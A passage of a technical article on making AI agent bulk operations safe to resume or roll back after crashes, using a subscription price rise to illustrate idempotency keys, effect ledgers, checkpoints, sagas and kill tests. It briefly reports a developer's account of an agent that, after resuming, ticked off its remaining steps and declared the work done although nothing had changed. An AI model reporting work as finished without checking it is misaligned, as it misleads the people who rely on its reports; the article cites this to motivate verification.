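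The company can avoid most of this by having the agent judge every customer before any price changes. The harness saves each decision, and an ordinary program then changes the prices from the saved list. If that program halts, it can continue without asking the model again. If the halt comes during the judging, the harness should keep the finished decisions and use the same model version for the rest. If that version is no longer available, the new one can judge a few hundred finished customers again to show how much its judgments differ. Xie and Alanwar also recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt. This costs more, but the provider can reuse its processing of the shared instructions, which removes most of the extra cost.

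### Identifiers the harness must own

An agent can help plan the price rise, but the harness should assign every identifier that has to survive a restart:

| Identifier | Where it comes from | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, such as "price-rise-2026" | The company, before slice 1 | Only if the company wants the effect again, for instance after a rollback |
| Subscription | The billing service | Never |
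| Step, such as "set-price" or "send-email" | The harness's list of steps | Never within the operation |
| Slice | A list saved before slice 1 | Never within the operation |
| Run number, used for fencing | The harness | At every restart |
| Model version and instructions, if the model judges items | The harness | Only by a recorded decision |

The model does not need access to the idempotency key. If a write has an unknown outcome, the harness can resend the saved request without having the model regenerate it, so temperature and context cannot change the request.

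Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a harness that works similarly. It gives each action an identifier and computes the key from that identifier and the request's contents. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, it produced no repeated effects, while each of three simpler versions produced 117. However, Xu recorded the model's responses in advance and replayed them, so every repeat was identical to the original. The experiment shows that a stable identifier works, but it did not test whether a harness can match a newly written request to an earlier operation.

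In a bulk operation, the harness can easily recognise a repeated step because each step has a known target, such as the price of subscription 42. Repeats are harder to recognise when the agent chooses its own steps. If an agent arranging a trip books a hotel again after a crash, the harness can't distinguish a repeat from a booking for a second room. Jarmak gives the example of the identifier "run-42/step-9", which works as long as step nine is still the same action, but an agent that has made a new plan may use step nine for something else. Jarmak also notes that no controlled result shows one design to be reliable across different kinds of work.

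Identifiers can't prevent a first-time deletion or a wrong new order, so Trofimov and Novikov also recommend limiting what an agent may write during recovery. For the price rise, the harness could give the resumed agent only one tool that can write, which sets a subscription on the saved list to its planned price. The agent then couldn't delete a plan or move a customer to another one, even if it misunderstood what had happened in slice 38.

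## What must be recorded so that the operation can resume?

A worker that takes over the price rise after a crash has only the information that the previous worker saved. The checkpoint "37 complete" doesn't cover the 4,203 writes that the tool had already sent in slice 38. The tool therefore also has to record progress within each slice, and it can crash while recording it.

### Two crash windows

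Suppose the tool raises subscription 42 by 10% without a key and notes its progress in a separate file. It can take these two steps in either order, but a crash between them causes the same trouble as in a service that stores a key and a price change separately:

| Order | After the crash | After resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Note, then price change | The file lists 42 as done, but the price is $10.00 | **The tool skips 42, which stays at $10.00** |
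| Price change, then note | The price is $11.00, but the file does not list 42 | **The tool raises 42 again, to $12.10** |

Faster code makes a crash between a write and its record less likely but can't rule it out. If every write is safe to repeat, the tool should record each one after making it, so that a crash in between leads to a harmless repeat instead of a skipped item. NVIDIA's *Resumable Processing* describes this case in the data-processing tool NeMo Curator, which processes a source again if it stops after writing the output but before recording completion. NVIDIA therefore recommends outputs that are safe to repeat, file names that stay the same on every run, or atomic writes.

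### Saving the change and the record together

If the tool can write directly to the billing database, it can keep its progress there and update it in the same transaction as the prices. Suppose the subscriptions have the numbers 1 to 1,000,000 and the tool changes 100 at a time:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE progress SET last_id = 374300
WHERE operation = 'price-rise-2026' AND last_id = 374200;
UPDATE subscriptions SET price = price * 1.1
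WHERE id BETWEEN 374201 AND 374300;
COMMIT;
```

As with the unique constraint, even "raise by 10%" is safe here, because the prices can't change unless the marker changes too. The condition on `last_id` protects against a second worker that starts from the same place. That worker's first command matches no row, and the worker must then cancel the transaction.

The mark for run 7, which the tool stores in the same write as the price, serves the same purpose for a single subscription. A later run 8 has to treat subscriptions marked by either run as done, so the company should also record which runs belong to the operation.

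### Intent, keyed write, completion

An outside billing service can't take part in the company's transaction. The harness then needs three steps, which Jarmak describes for agents in general:

1. It saves an intent record with the subscription, the new price and the idempotency key.
2. It sends the write with that key.
3. When the service answers, it saves a completion record with the answer.

| Crash | Ledger entry for subscription 42 | What the new worker does |
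|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | None | Starts with step 1 |
| After step 1, before the service changes the price | Intent only | Resends with the same key, and the service changes the price |
| After the service changes the price, before step 3 | Intent only | Resends with the same key, and the service returns its first answer |
| After step 3 | Intent and completion | Skips it |

If the service accepts no keys, the harness should mark a write that has only an intent record as unknown and stop. Jarmak killed a simple version of a program that merges code changes after it had requested a merge but before it recorded completion. On restart, it requested the merge again and reported success. A version with intent records requested one merge, asked a person for help and marked the job as failed. Reporting failure was better because the software could not determine whether the merge had gone through.

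Each irreversible write needs its own record. One of Jarmak's systems kept a single record for an irreversible write and a read that could fail temporarily. When the read failed, the system closed the record, and the write, which it had never attempted, no longer appeared in its reports.

Nexilume Research (2026), in *Nexus*, tested such records in an agent platform. When a worker died during a test task, its replacement repeated six additions that had already taken effect. With a journal of operations, the replacement repeated none, but the journal added an average of 0.93 seconds to an undisturbed task. In a separate test, the crash came after an operation took effect but before its completion was recorded. In that case, the receiving system also had to recognise the repeat.

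### The effect ledger

The harness can keep these records in an effect ledger, with one row for each intended write. Trofimov and Novikov distinguish an operation from the attempts to carry it out, so a retry is a second attempt at the same operation. After the halt, with writes sent and answered in order, part of the ledger for slice 38 would look like this:

| Subscription | Planned price | Attempts | Status |
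|---|---|---|---|
| 374,200 | $11.00 | 1 | Done |
| 374,201 | $11.00 | 1 | Unknown |
| 374,202 | $11.00 | 1 | Unknown |
| 374,203 | $11.00 | 1 | Unknown |
| 374,204 | $11.00 | 0 | Planned |

Retrying subscription 374,201 would raise its attempt count to 2 without adding a row to the ledger. If the ledger had a row for each attempt, someone counting rows could mistake the retry for a second price change.

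*Always-On Agents* recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. Suppose the company later finds that one imported file listed the wrong contract for 600 customers. The links let it look up which price changes depended on that file and correct only those.

Cleanup jobs should not delete a completed row while the operation could still restart. Like an idempotency key, the row must be kept until no retry is possible.

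### A position marker or a status for each item

A position marker is a single value, such as `last_id = 374200`. It is cheap to store, but everything up to it must be finished and everything after it untouched. A ledger takes up more space, though a million rows of 100 bytes each need only 100 MB. The two behave differently when the work doesn't go in order or the items change:

| Event during the run | Position marker | Status for each item on a saved list |
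|---|---|---|
| One price change fails | The marker has to wait, or the tool forgets the failure | The tool records the failure and continues |
| Several workers finish out of order | The marker can't pass the lowest unfinished item | Each item has its own status |
| A new customer joins at $11.00 | The tool may reach the new subscription last and charge $12.10 | The subscription is not on the list, so the tool ignores it |
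| A customer cancels | No harm if the marker is a subscription number | The tool records that the subscription no longer exists |

Recording progress as a count is riskier than recording the number of the last subscription changed. If 500 of the first 370,000 customers cancel overnight, a tool that resumes by skipping "the first 370,000 subscriptions" will skip 500 that it never changed.

The order must also depend on something the operation doesn't change. *Maintenance Tasks*, the documentation of Shopify's library for bulk data changes, warns that the library may skip or repeat records if the values it sorts by change during the run. If the price tool processed subscriptions from cheapest to most expensive, each one it raised from $10.00 to $11.00 would move ahead of the marker. The tool would reach it again, raise it to $12.10, and never finish.

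A list of completed slices falls between the two designs. NVIDIA stores the identifiers of completed slices of the input, so slices can finish in any order. If a crash interrupts a slice, the whole slice must still be repeated.

Sometimes the output itself shows how far the work got. 37signals' *Making export jobs more reliable* describes an export program that starts from the beginning after every interruption and skips each entity whose output already exists. Where the normal output doesn't clearly show what is done, the program writes a small extra file, called a waypoint. An export that runs for three days may stop and resume dozens of times, but it spends only two or three minutes in total getting back to where it was.

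### Working designs at GitLab and Shopify

The software company GitLab built a framework for large data changes when it had to update more than 8.5 billion records. GitLab's *Batched Background Migrations* explains that the older background jobs couldn't react when the database was overloaded. The new framework adjusts the amount of work every two minutes and can pause during an incident.

GitLab's developer guide *Batched background migrations* describes how the framework works. The framework creates one database record for the whole migration, which stores the migration's lowest and highest positions, and one job record for each batch. If a job fails, the framework retries it. If the job keeps failing because a query takes too long, the framework splits it into two smaller jobs. In the price rise, slice 38 could become two jobs of 5,000, which is another reason to keep slice numbers out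 of idempotency keys.

The framework also checks the database's health after each job and pauses the migration for ten minutes if, for example, too many changes are waiting to be archived. A pause between jobs leaves no batch half done, but a failed job may have changed some of its rows, so GitLab requires every job to be safe to repeat.

The highest position is fixed at the start, so rows added later need separate treatment. GitLab tells developers to save new data in both the old and new forms, as in the dual-write stage of expand-and-contract. Migrations are not allowed to use the application's ordinary code, because it could change in a new release while the migration is still running. Developers must also wait until a final check confirms that the migration has finished before they rely on the migrated data.

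Shopify's library saves a position marker and calls a piece of code for each item. That code must also be safe to repeat, and should take less than 25 seconds so that the library can stop between items. The library distinguishes several kinds of halt:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pausing | A person has asked for a pause, but work is still finishing |
| Paused | Work has stopped, and a person can resume it |
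| Interrupted | The servers stopped the work briefly, for example during a software update |
| Cancelling | A person has cancelled the task, but work is still finishing |
| Cancelled | Work has stopped, and nobody can resume it |
| Errored | The task's own code failed |

An agent that checks such a task should wait for "paused" before it counts the changed items. The documentation also advises against using the library if an application can't handle a half-completed migration.

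### What else an agent's checkpoint needs

GitLab's and Shopify's jobs run code that developers wrote in advance. An agent may have chosen the method itself, and much of its reasoning may exist only in a conversation that the next worker won't have. Its checkpoint therefore needs more than progress:

| Record | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | The saved list of subscriptions and new prices | The agent recalculates from current prices and plans $12.10 |
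| Code and model versions | The versions of the price tool and the model | A new version rounds prices or judges customers differently |
| Decisions already made | Customers exempt because of financial difficulty | The agent judges a customer twice and reaches opposite decisions |
| Open unknowns | Subscriptions 374,201 to 374,203 | The agent treats them as unchanged |
| Scope of the approval | 10%, for this list, once, before 1 July | The agent continues after the approval has lapsed, or applies it to other customers |

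A plan can change during the run, so Jarmak recommends numbering each revision and storing the number with the checkpoint. A worker that can't read all of a checkpoint, perhaps because the format has changed, should reject it. If the worker loads only the parts it can read, it continues from a state the original run was never in.

The record of progress should come from tool replies or the billing service, since an agent's own notes may be wrong. Jarmak cites a developer's account of an agent that resumed work and found its task list nearly all ticked off and no unsaved edits in the folder. The agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the work done. The folder had no unsaved edits because the earlier attempt had changed nothing, which a comparison of the code before and after would have shown.

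An approval can also go out of date during a halt. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approved payment to a supplier whom the company then blocks. Its system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task and a revision of the plan, and allows it to be used only once. If the state or the plan changes, the approval no longer works. If the system crashes after claiming an approval, the approval stays claimed, so a retry needs a new one.

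Applying this rule strictly to the price rise would invalidate the approval every time a customer changed plan. The company should decide in advance which changes matter. A customer's new contract could require a new review of that customer only, while a new price list should stop the whole operation.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving the plan, the agent's history and the other records takes time, and so does repeating work after a halt. John W. Young published a formula in 1974 for balancing the two. Let C be the time to save a checkpoint, M the average time between halts, and T the time between checkpoints.

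Saving takes up a share C/T of the running time. A halt comes on average halfway between two checkpoints and loses T/2 of work, and halts occur once in every M, so repeated work takes up a share T/(2M). The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives:

T = √(2 × C × M)

If a checkpoint takes 2 seconds and halts come every 3 hours (10,800 seconds), T = √(2 × 2 × 10,800), or about 208 seconds. A tool that changed 50 subscriptions a second would need 200 seconds for a slice, almost exactly this interval. The price tool in the example needs only 120 seconds, so the best interval is a little under two slices. Over a run of 3 hours and 20 minutes, the expected cost would be:

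| Save a checkpoint every | Saving | Repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,400 s | 6 s | 40 minutes |
| Slice (120 seconds) | 200 s | 67 s | 4.4 minutes |
| 208 seconds | 115 s | 115 s | 3.9 minutes |
| 2 slices | 100 s | 133 s | 3.9 minutes |
| 10 slices | 20 s | 667 s | 11.4 minutes |

Saving a checkpoint after each slice adds only half a minute compared with the best interval, and is easier to understand. The estimate of M can be rough, because the best interval would only double if halts really came every 12 hours. Planned pauses shouldn't count towards M, because the harness can save a checkpoint before it stops.

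The formula counts repeated work only as lost time, but repeating a "raise by 10%" also gives a customer the wrong price. Frequent checkpoints mean fewer repeats but don't make them safe, so the ledger still needs an entry for every write. Writing a small entry should take far less than 2 seconds.

### Durable execution by replay

Durable execution engines, such as Temporal and DBOS, save progress automatically. A developer writes the price rise as an ordinary program that loops over the 100 slices and marks each slice as a step. The engine saves the result of every finished step.

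After the crash in slice 38, a new worker runs the program again from its first line. For slices 1 to 37, the engine returns the saved results instead of carrying out the steps again, which takes moments. Slice 38 has no saved result, so the worker carries out the whole slice, including the 4,200 changes that had already gone through. The engine has no record of those changes, so each write still needs a key.

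Replay works only if the program runs the same steps in the same order each time. If it reads the clock, draws a random number or goes through the slices in a different order, it may reach a step that doesn't match the saved history. Developers therefore put anything unpredictable, such as a call to a model, inside a step. The engine can then save the reply and return it after a crash, even if a new call would produce a different one.

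Changing the program can also cause problems. If a new version adds a step before slice 1, it doesn't match the history of a run that started last week, so that run has to continue on the old version or through a branch in the code written for older runs.

Jarmak suggests that a durable execution engine is worthwhile only if a crash would lose valuable work in progress, the program waits for outside events such as an approval, or it causes effects that nobody can undo. Otherwise, a timer, a lock and a fresh read of the data are enough. One of Jarmak's own jobs, which runs for about 44 seconds every two hours, needs nothing more. In another project, adding durable execution took 11,662 lines of code, mostly for keys, tests and reconciliation rather than the steps themselves.

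### What agent frameworks do when they resume

Many agent frameworks have their own checkpoints instead of a durable execution engine. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, sets out six properties that such a framework should have:

| Property | Meaning | A violation in the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | A resumed run continues from its recorded state | The tool rebuilds its price list from the start |
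| Effect exactly-once | A completed effect does not happen again | The tool raises slice 12 twice |
| Fork determinism | If a person goes back and answers an approval differently, the new branch follows the new answer | A manager changes 10% to 5%, but the agent applies 10% again |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save malformed data | It saves a list with a missing price, which fails later |
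| Consume-once | One approval permits an action once | A double click on "Approve" raises prices twice |
| Recovery determinism | Two restarts from the same records make the same decisions | One restart skips slice 38 and another repeats it |

Khan used a computer model to check that a system can have all six at once, but two of them conflict if messages carry no identifier. Suppose "approve" arrives a second time. The system should ignore it if the network duplicated the message, but repeat the action if a person deliberately wants to run that branch again. The message looks the same in both cases, so no framework can always choose correctly. Each request therefore needs an identifier or a flag that marks a deliberate new branch.

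Khan then tested five frameworks, in versions current in July 2026, with short scripts that involved no AI model. A separate ledger counted the effects:

| Framework | Completed work after a restart | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Repeated after a crash, but not after an approval pause | Ignored a changed answer and silently saved malformed data |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Repeated with one of two ways of pausing, as its documentation warns | Followed a changed answer |
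| CrewAI | Repeated, although the documentation of its checkpoints promises otherwise | Its own final state looked correct |
| pydantic-graph | Not repeated, because it could not resume after a crash inside a step | Resumed correctly after a crash between steps |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Not repeated when Khan restored the same state twice | Rejected altered data |

Some of these tests simulated a crash with an error in the program, which might not behave like a real crash. Khan also killed LangGraph's process just after it had saved a task's result, and a new process ran the task again. In a small workflow that saved data five times, Khan killed the process after each save. LangGraph repeated completed work at all four points before the end of the workflow.

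CrewAI rebuilt its state from the initial values and ran the first step again, so its counter ended at the correct number even though the outside effect had happened twice. A company that checked only the framework's state would find nothing wrong, even if a customer had paid twice.

Khan confirmed, using two Claude models in LangGraph, that the new answer was ignored. In all 80 runs, the agent received a different answer but acted on the first one again. The choice of model made no difference because LangGraph replaced the new answer before the model could use it.

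These tests show how particular versions behave but don't measure how often companies run into the faults. Khan also tested DBOS on the same kind of workflow, and it passed every test, including a real kill. Answering an approval took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long with DBOS as with LangGraph's checkpoints, which would rarely matter for an operation that waits hours for a person.

### One approval used many times

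A run paused for approval may be stored in a shared database that several servers can read. If two servers receive the approval, perhaps because a message queue delivered it twice, both may resume the run.

Khan tried this in LangGraph with 2 to 16 processes and two kinds of database. Across 400 trials with one approval each, the approved action ran 2,628 times instead of 400. When 16 processes resumed together, it ran 16 times in every trial. If the action were "raise by 10%" without a key, those 16 runs would raise a $10.00 subscription to $45.95.

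The processes all read that the approval is waiting before any of them records that it has been used. The action can be repeated this way for as long as the approved step is running. When four processes started within a second of each other and the step took two seconds, all four carried out the action. When the step took almost no time, processes started the same way carried out only slightly more than one action per approval on average. If an agent waits for a model's reply during the step, the action could remain repeatable for many seconds.

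The repair resembles the condition on `last_id` in the price tool's transaction. Each process tries to add a claim for the approval to the shared database, which accepts only one. Khan's first version made the claim when LangGraph saved the answer, but by then the losing process could already have started the action. The second version made the claim when the process first read the paused run. The action then ran only once in each of the ten trials on each database, and also when the two processes ran on different machines.

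Khan's repair is optional because it has a side effect. LangGraph uses the same function to look at a paused run and to resume it, so opening a run just to inspect it can use up the approval. Programs that inspect runs have to set an option to avoid this.

### Restarts with a missing final record

EffectMatch compares the changes an action makes with those the application approved. It saves a final record of the result, and later work may start only if that record confirms success. To test restarts with EffectMatch, Zhang and colleagues replayed 18 shopping, customer support and travel tasks five times in each of six scenarios, for 540 runs. After each run, two new processes checked whether later work could start.

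| Process stopped | Correct data saved | Final record saved | Later work allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not before the end | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Before saving the data | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| After saving the data, before the final record | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| After saving the final record | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |

When the crash came in the second window, after the data were written but before the final record was, EffectMatch repeated nothing but held up all 90 tasks, even though their data were correct. The new processes only read existing records and couldn't reconstruct a missing one, so a person or another program would have had to settle each case.

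For a single large payment, that delay is reasonable because it avoids a duplicate. For thousands of price changes it would be tedious, and a harness can usually resend each change with its original key instead. The two remaining scenarios deliberately left out a write. In 35 of 90 runs the final data were correct anyway, and EffectMatch allowed later work only after those runs. The tasks ran in local simulators with expected results from earlier clean runs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a company could specify the right result in advance.

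### A kill test

A team can find out whether its own operation resumes correctly by killing the worker in the crash window. Jarmak describes a method for agents in general, which would look like this for the price rise:

1. **Write down the expected result.** After the restart, each of 100 test subscriptions costs $11.00, and the test billing service has logged exactly one change for each.
2. **Choose the exact point.** The tool pauses after the service has raised subscription 42 but before the harness saves the completion record. A kill "two seconds after the start" could land anywhere.
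3. **Kill the worker.** The team uses a signal that the process can't catch, so that it has no chance to tidy up, and checks that the process really ended that way.
4. **Start a new worker.** It gets only the records that it would have in real use. The test program must not tell it that the price has changed.
5. **Count the effects in the billing service.** The agent's report and the framework's state are not enough, as the CrewAI result shows.

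The harness passes if it gets the service's original response, reaches the same final prices without a second increase, or stops and lists subscription 42 as unknown. It fails if it silently treats the increase as having succeeded or failed.

The team should also test a version designed to fail, which restarts from the first subscription and sends "raise by 10%" without keys. Subscription 42 should end at $12.10. If it ends at $11.00, either the kill missed the window or the test service masks repeats, so a pass by the real version is not evidence that it resumes safely.

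Jarmak also recommends killing the worker before it sends the request, after it sends the request but before the service acts, and after it saves the completion record. Killing it several times in one run can reveal faults that a single restart doesn't, such as a growing queue of retries. For an operation that needs approval, the team should also start two workers at once from the same paused run.

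Passing the kill test applies only to the versions tested. LangGraph's bug tracker lists two faults in the 1.1 releases that made resumed runs repeat work, and Khan found neither in version 1.2.9. A team that upgrades its framework, price tool or billing service should therefore repeat the test before the next bulk operation.

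## After a halt, should the operation be finished, undone or left as it is?

A worker with good records can resume the price rise, but whether it should depends on why the run stopped. If a spend limit halted the run, the price rise itself is probably fine. If a manager pressed Stop after noticing a wrong price, finishing the run would give more customers wrong prices.

The company can leave the mixed state alone for now (hold), resume the operation unchanged, repair it and roll forward, or roll back. In the table below, the company has already fenced off run 7 and found that one of the 3 unanswered writes took effect, so 374,201 subscriptions have the new price and 625,799 don't.

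| Choice | What must be true first | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Every invoice is correct while prices are mixed | Customers pay different prices for the same plan | People forget about it, and a later operation assumes that all prices match |
| Resume unchanged | The change is correct, and every step is safe to repeat | About 2 hours and 5 minutes of work | A fault nobody noticed spreads to 625,799 more customers |
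| Repair and roll forward | Somebody understands the fault and has tested the repair | Time for the repair, then corrections to finished items as well as the remaining work | The repair halts too, which leaves three kinds of item instead of two |
| Roll back | The company has the old prices, and its programs still work with them | About 75 minutes of work, plus refunds | It overwrites newer changes, or halts partway |

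The company doesn't have to treat every subscription the same way. Suppose 2,000 customers have contracts that fix their price until December, and the agent has already raised the price for 748 of them. The company could restore those 748 prices, take all 2,000 customers off the saved list, and resume for everyone else.

### What to find out, and in what order

The company should first check whether the mixed state is causing harm. If it is, the company should stop the harm before deciding whether to finish or undo the operation. For the business customer with 40 subscriptions at two prices, it could suspend the invoice for a day. If the mixed state is harmless, the company can safely wait for a while, but a rollback will become more expensive. If billing dates are spread evenly over a 30-day month, about 12,500 of the changed customers pay $11.00 on any given day, and a rollback would mean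 refunding each of them $1.00.

The next question is whether the change itself is faulty. The reason for the halt can help answer this, as can comparing a sample of finished subscriptions with the approved list. If the change is correct and the company still wants it, resuming is usually best. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, recommends retrying first and undoing finished work only as a last resort.

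If the change is faulty, the company has to check whether it can still restore the old state. It needs the old prices, as well as programs and inputs that work with them. Knight's technicians had the old code but not the old inputs. In a migration, the old state can no longer be restored once servers stop writing the old column.

The last thing to check is what has happened since the change. According to InfoQ (2018), routine maintenance in October 2018 cut a network link for 43 seconds at GitHub, which hosts software projects, and in that time its East Coast data centre accepted writes that it did not copy to the West Coast. The West Coast databases then started accepting new writes as well. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), they had taken in nearly 40 minutes of users' data by the time engineers were working out how to return to the East Coast. Going straight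 back would have lost that data, so GitHub chose what it calls "failing-forward". To keep users' work, it accepted 24 hours of degraded service, with some outdated and inconsistent information.

### How a saga undoes finished steps

In a saga, the sequence of short transactions that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed, each transaction T has a compensating transaction C. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

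- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, in which every step completes
- T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, in which the first j steps complete and the system then compensates for them in reverse order

The undo runs in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If an operation creates a new price list and then moves customers onto it, the company has to move the customers off the list before deleting it. The million price changes don't depend on each other, so their order doesn't matter. Microsoft notes that some undo steps can run in parallel, and that it can make sense to start with the data where inconsistency does the most damage.

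The system logs the decision to undo before it runs the first compensation. Otherwise, after a crash during the rollback, a new worker might find a half-finished price rise and start raising prices again. An agent's harness needs the same record and the compensating code, which one of the 1987 designs stores in the database before the main work begins.

A saga never needs compensations if every step succeeds when the system retries it often enough and nobody may cancel the saga, because the system can always finish. Garcia-Molina and Salem's example is a bank that calculates interest on all its accounts, where a failure on one account doesn't affect the others. The price rise is similar, as long as the new prices are right.

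A compensation reverses the effect of a step, which is not always the same as restoring the earlier data. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations. A saga reserves a seat, bringing the count to 41, and another customer's booking then brings it to 42. If the saga cancels its reservation by resetting the count to 40, the other customer's booking is lost from the count too, so it should subtract one instead.

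### The step after which only completion is possible

Some steps have no good compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a transaction that fires a missile. They think a second letter can make up for a mistaken one and a message to the bank can stop a cheque, but they would rather not need such remedies.

Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* uses the term "pivot transaction" for the point of no return. If a step fails before the pivot, the operation can be rolled back. After the pivot, the remaining steps must complete, so each must be safe to retry until it succeeds.

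In the price rise, deleting the saved list of old prices would be a pivot, because the company could no longer tell what each customer used to pay. It should keep the list until it is sure it won't roll back. The e-mails announcing the new price are a milder case. If the tool sends them after each slice, 370,000 customers will have been told the new price by the time of the halt, and a rollback means writing to all of them again. Sending the e-mails last avoids this, but only works if customers are not entitled to advance notice. If they are, the company has to announce the change first, and should complete all its checks before doing so.

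### Restoring 374,201 prices

Suppose the company decides the next morning to undo the agent's changes. Overnight, 900 of the customers the agent had changed moved to other plans, and so did 1,500 of those it never reached.

Restoring the previous day's backup of the table would return every raised price to $10.00, but it would also erase all 2,400 plan changes. Customers who joined overnight would disappear from the table, and those who cancelled would be listed as customers again and receive invoices. If the backup includes access rights, restoring it can also undo changes to those. *Always-On Agents* gives the example of a recovery that re-grants a revoked permission.

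Dividing each raised price by 1.1 doesn't require the backup, but it assumes that the current price is the old price multiplied by 1.1 exactly once. If the agent raised a $10.00 subscription twice, the price is now $12.10, and one division leaves it at $11.00. This error is hard to find afterwards because $11.00 looks like an ordinary new price.

The better method restores each saved old price, but only where the subscription is still as the operation left it:

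```sql
UPDATE subscriptions
SET price = 10.00, price_run = 8
WHERE id = 42 AND price = 11.00
  AND price_run = 7 AND plan = 'basic';
```

The $10.00 comes from the saved list, and 8 is the number of the rollback run. The condition on the plan protects a customer who has moved to a different plan that also costs $11.00. Without it, the command would still match that customer if the plan change left the mark for run 7 in place.

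The three methods give these results, with the wrong ones in bold:

| What happened to the subscription | Price now | Right price | Restore the backup | Divide marked prices by 1.1 | Restore saved price on condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised once | $11.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Raised once, then moved to a $15.00 plan | $15.00 | $15.00 | **$10.00** | **$13.64** | $15.00 |
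| Raised once, then support restored $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | **$9.09** | $10.00 |
| Raised twice by mistake | $12.10 | $10.00 | $10.00 | **$11.00** | **$12.10** |
| Joined after the backup at $11.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 | **Missing** | $11.00 | $11.00 |

Conditional restoration doesn't correct the subscription that the agent raised twice, but the command matches no row, which shows that something is wrong. The tool should list every marked subscription that doesn't match. Somebody can then check in the ledger whether both increases came from the agent and, if so, set the price of the subscription raised twice to $10.00.

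The 900 customers who changed plan will be on the same list. A few may have moved to a cheaper plan because of the price rise. The company can't tell from its database what they would want now, so it should write to them and offer the old plan at the old price.

If the company never saved the old prices, it can still load the backup into a separate database, read the prices from there, and apply the same conditions to the live table.

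The reservation count and the price need different undo rules, and an agent that has learned only one will get the other case wrong. Many people change the count, so the saga has to subtract its own contribution and leave everyone else's in place. A price belongs to one subscription, so the company can restore the saved value if nobody has changed it since.

### A rollback can halt too

The rollback takes about 75 minutes and can crash like any other bulk operation. The next worker may then repeat some of the compensations, so each one has to be idempotent. The conditional command is idempotent, because running it again changes nothing once the mark for run 8 is there. Subtracting one from a reservation count is not idempotent, and neither is issuing a refund. The refund needs an idempotency key that includes the invoice number, because a customer who has paid two invoices at $11.00 is owed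 two refunds.

Databases face the same problem when they recover from a crash. They keep a log from which they can undo or redo each change, which Gray (1981), in a paper on the database System R, calls the "DO, UNDO, REDO protocol". If the computer crashes during recovery, the database starts recovery again, so its undo steps must be idempotent too. Many databases also log each undo, so the next attempt can skip finished steps.

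Bogard's *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* also says that a compensation must be impossible to reject and must be commutative, so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. In the price rise, fencing off run 7 before the rollback prevents ordering problems, because no delayed increase can then be applied after its own compensation.

A compensation can fail because of a bug, and rerunning the same code will probably fail in the same way. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing a second version that uses a different method, or having a programmer repair the code by hand, which they call inelegant but practical. The saga holds no locks while it waits for the repair, so other users can keep working.

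### When later work depends on the change

A rollback can be technically possible and still leave things inconsistent, because somebody has already acted on the result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling agent. One step reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the next picks a time and sends invitations. The calendars used in the first step then turn out to be outdated. The harness can restore the first step and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new list of proposed times may not include the one in the invitations.

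DART is a program that decides whether an agent may roll back a single failed step. It looks for an earlier point from which the step can restart, and a point qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

- It is clear which step failed and which item it was working on.
- The step had finished a complete piece of work by that point.
- Restarting there repeats only this step and no unrelated work.
- The rules for outside effects allow a rollback past that point.

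DART also blocks the rollback if a later step that used the failed step's output has already finished. The agent then has to run the whole task again.

Yang and colleagues tested this by injecting failures into agents that plan routes, fill in schedules and diagnose faults. In the scheduling cases where later work was already final, restoring the state from the start of the failed step never worked. DART succeeded every time and repeated one action, while rerunning the task repeated 29. LangGraph's ordinary checkpoint restore failed in a similar scheduling test but worked in three others. In a wider audit of 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 rollbacks, none unsafe. It blocked the other 12: 7 would have crossed a forbidden outside effect, and 5 would have undone something that later work depended on.

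These results depend on people writing the rules correctly. Reviewers specified in advance where each step could restart, what it read and wrote, and which effects it could undo. Every failure was also visible to the harness. A real company may not know that a partner reads its price list every night. Yang and colleagues also describe rerunning the whole task as always safe, which is hard to accept for tasks with outside effects. Rerunning the scheduling task, for example, would send a second set of invitations.

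Garcia-Molina and Salem are less strict. If two parts of a saga run in parallel and one has read data that the other wrote, their system may compensate for the writer without first compensating for the reader. The right rule probably depends on whether the later work can be corrected separately. An invoice for $11.00 can be corrected separately because the company can refund $1.00 at any time. But if the agent has sent an invitation to a meeting at a time when nobody is free, it has to deal with the invitation before it changes the proposed times, because the invitation can't be corrected separately.

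### How recovery depends on when the fault strikes

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from a fault, separately from how well they do the task. Each task ran twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with one fault, and a recovery counted only if the agent had succeeded in the normal run. The main study used 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's structure, and two small Llama models. In each faulty run, the service made the change but its reply never arrived.

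Agents completed 83.5% of the 2,880 normal runs. Where they had succeeded normally, they recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of cases. The study compared three recovery methods:

| Method | Recovered | Runs with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times | 42.8% | 53.33% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Retry with a local journal that can't query the service | 43.9% | 51.7% |

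Keys helped so little because only three of the 12 services recognised them. In a follow-up with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise keys. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and no run had a duplicate.

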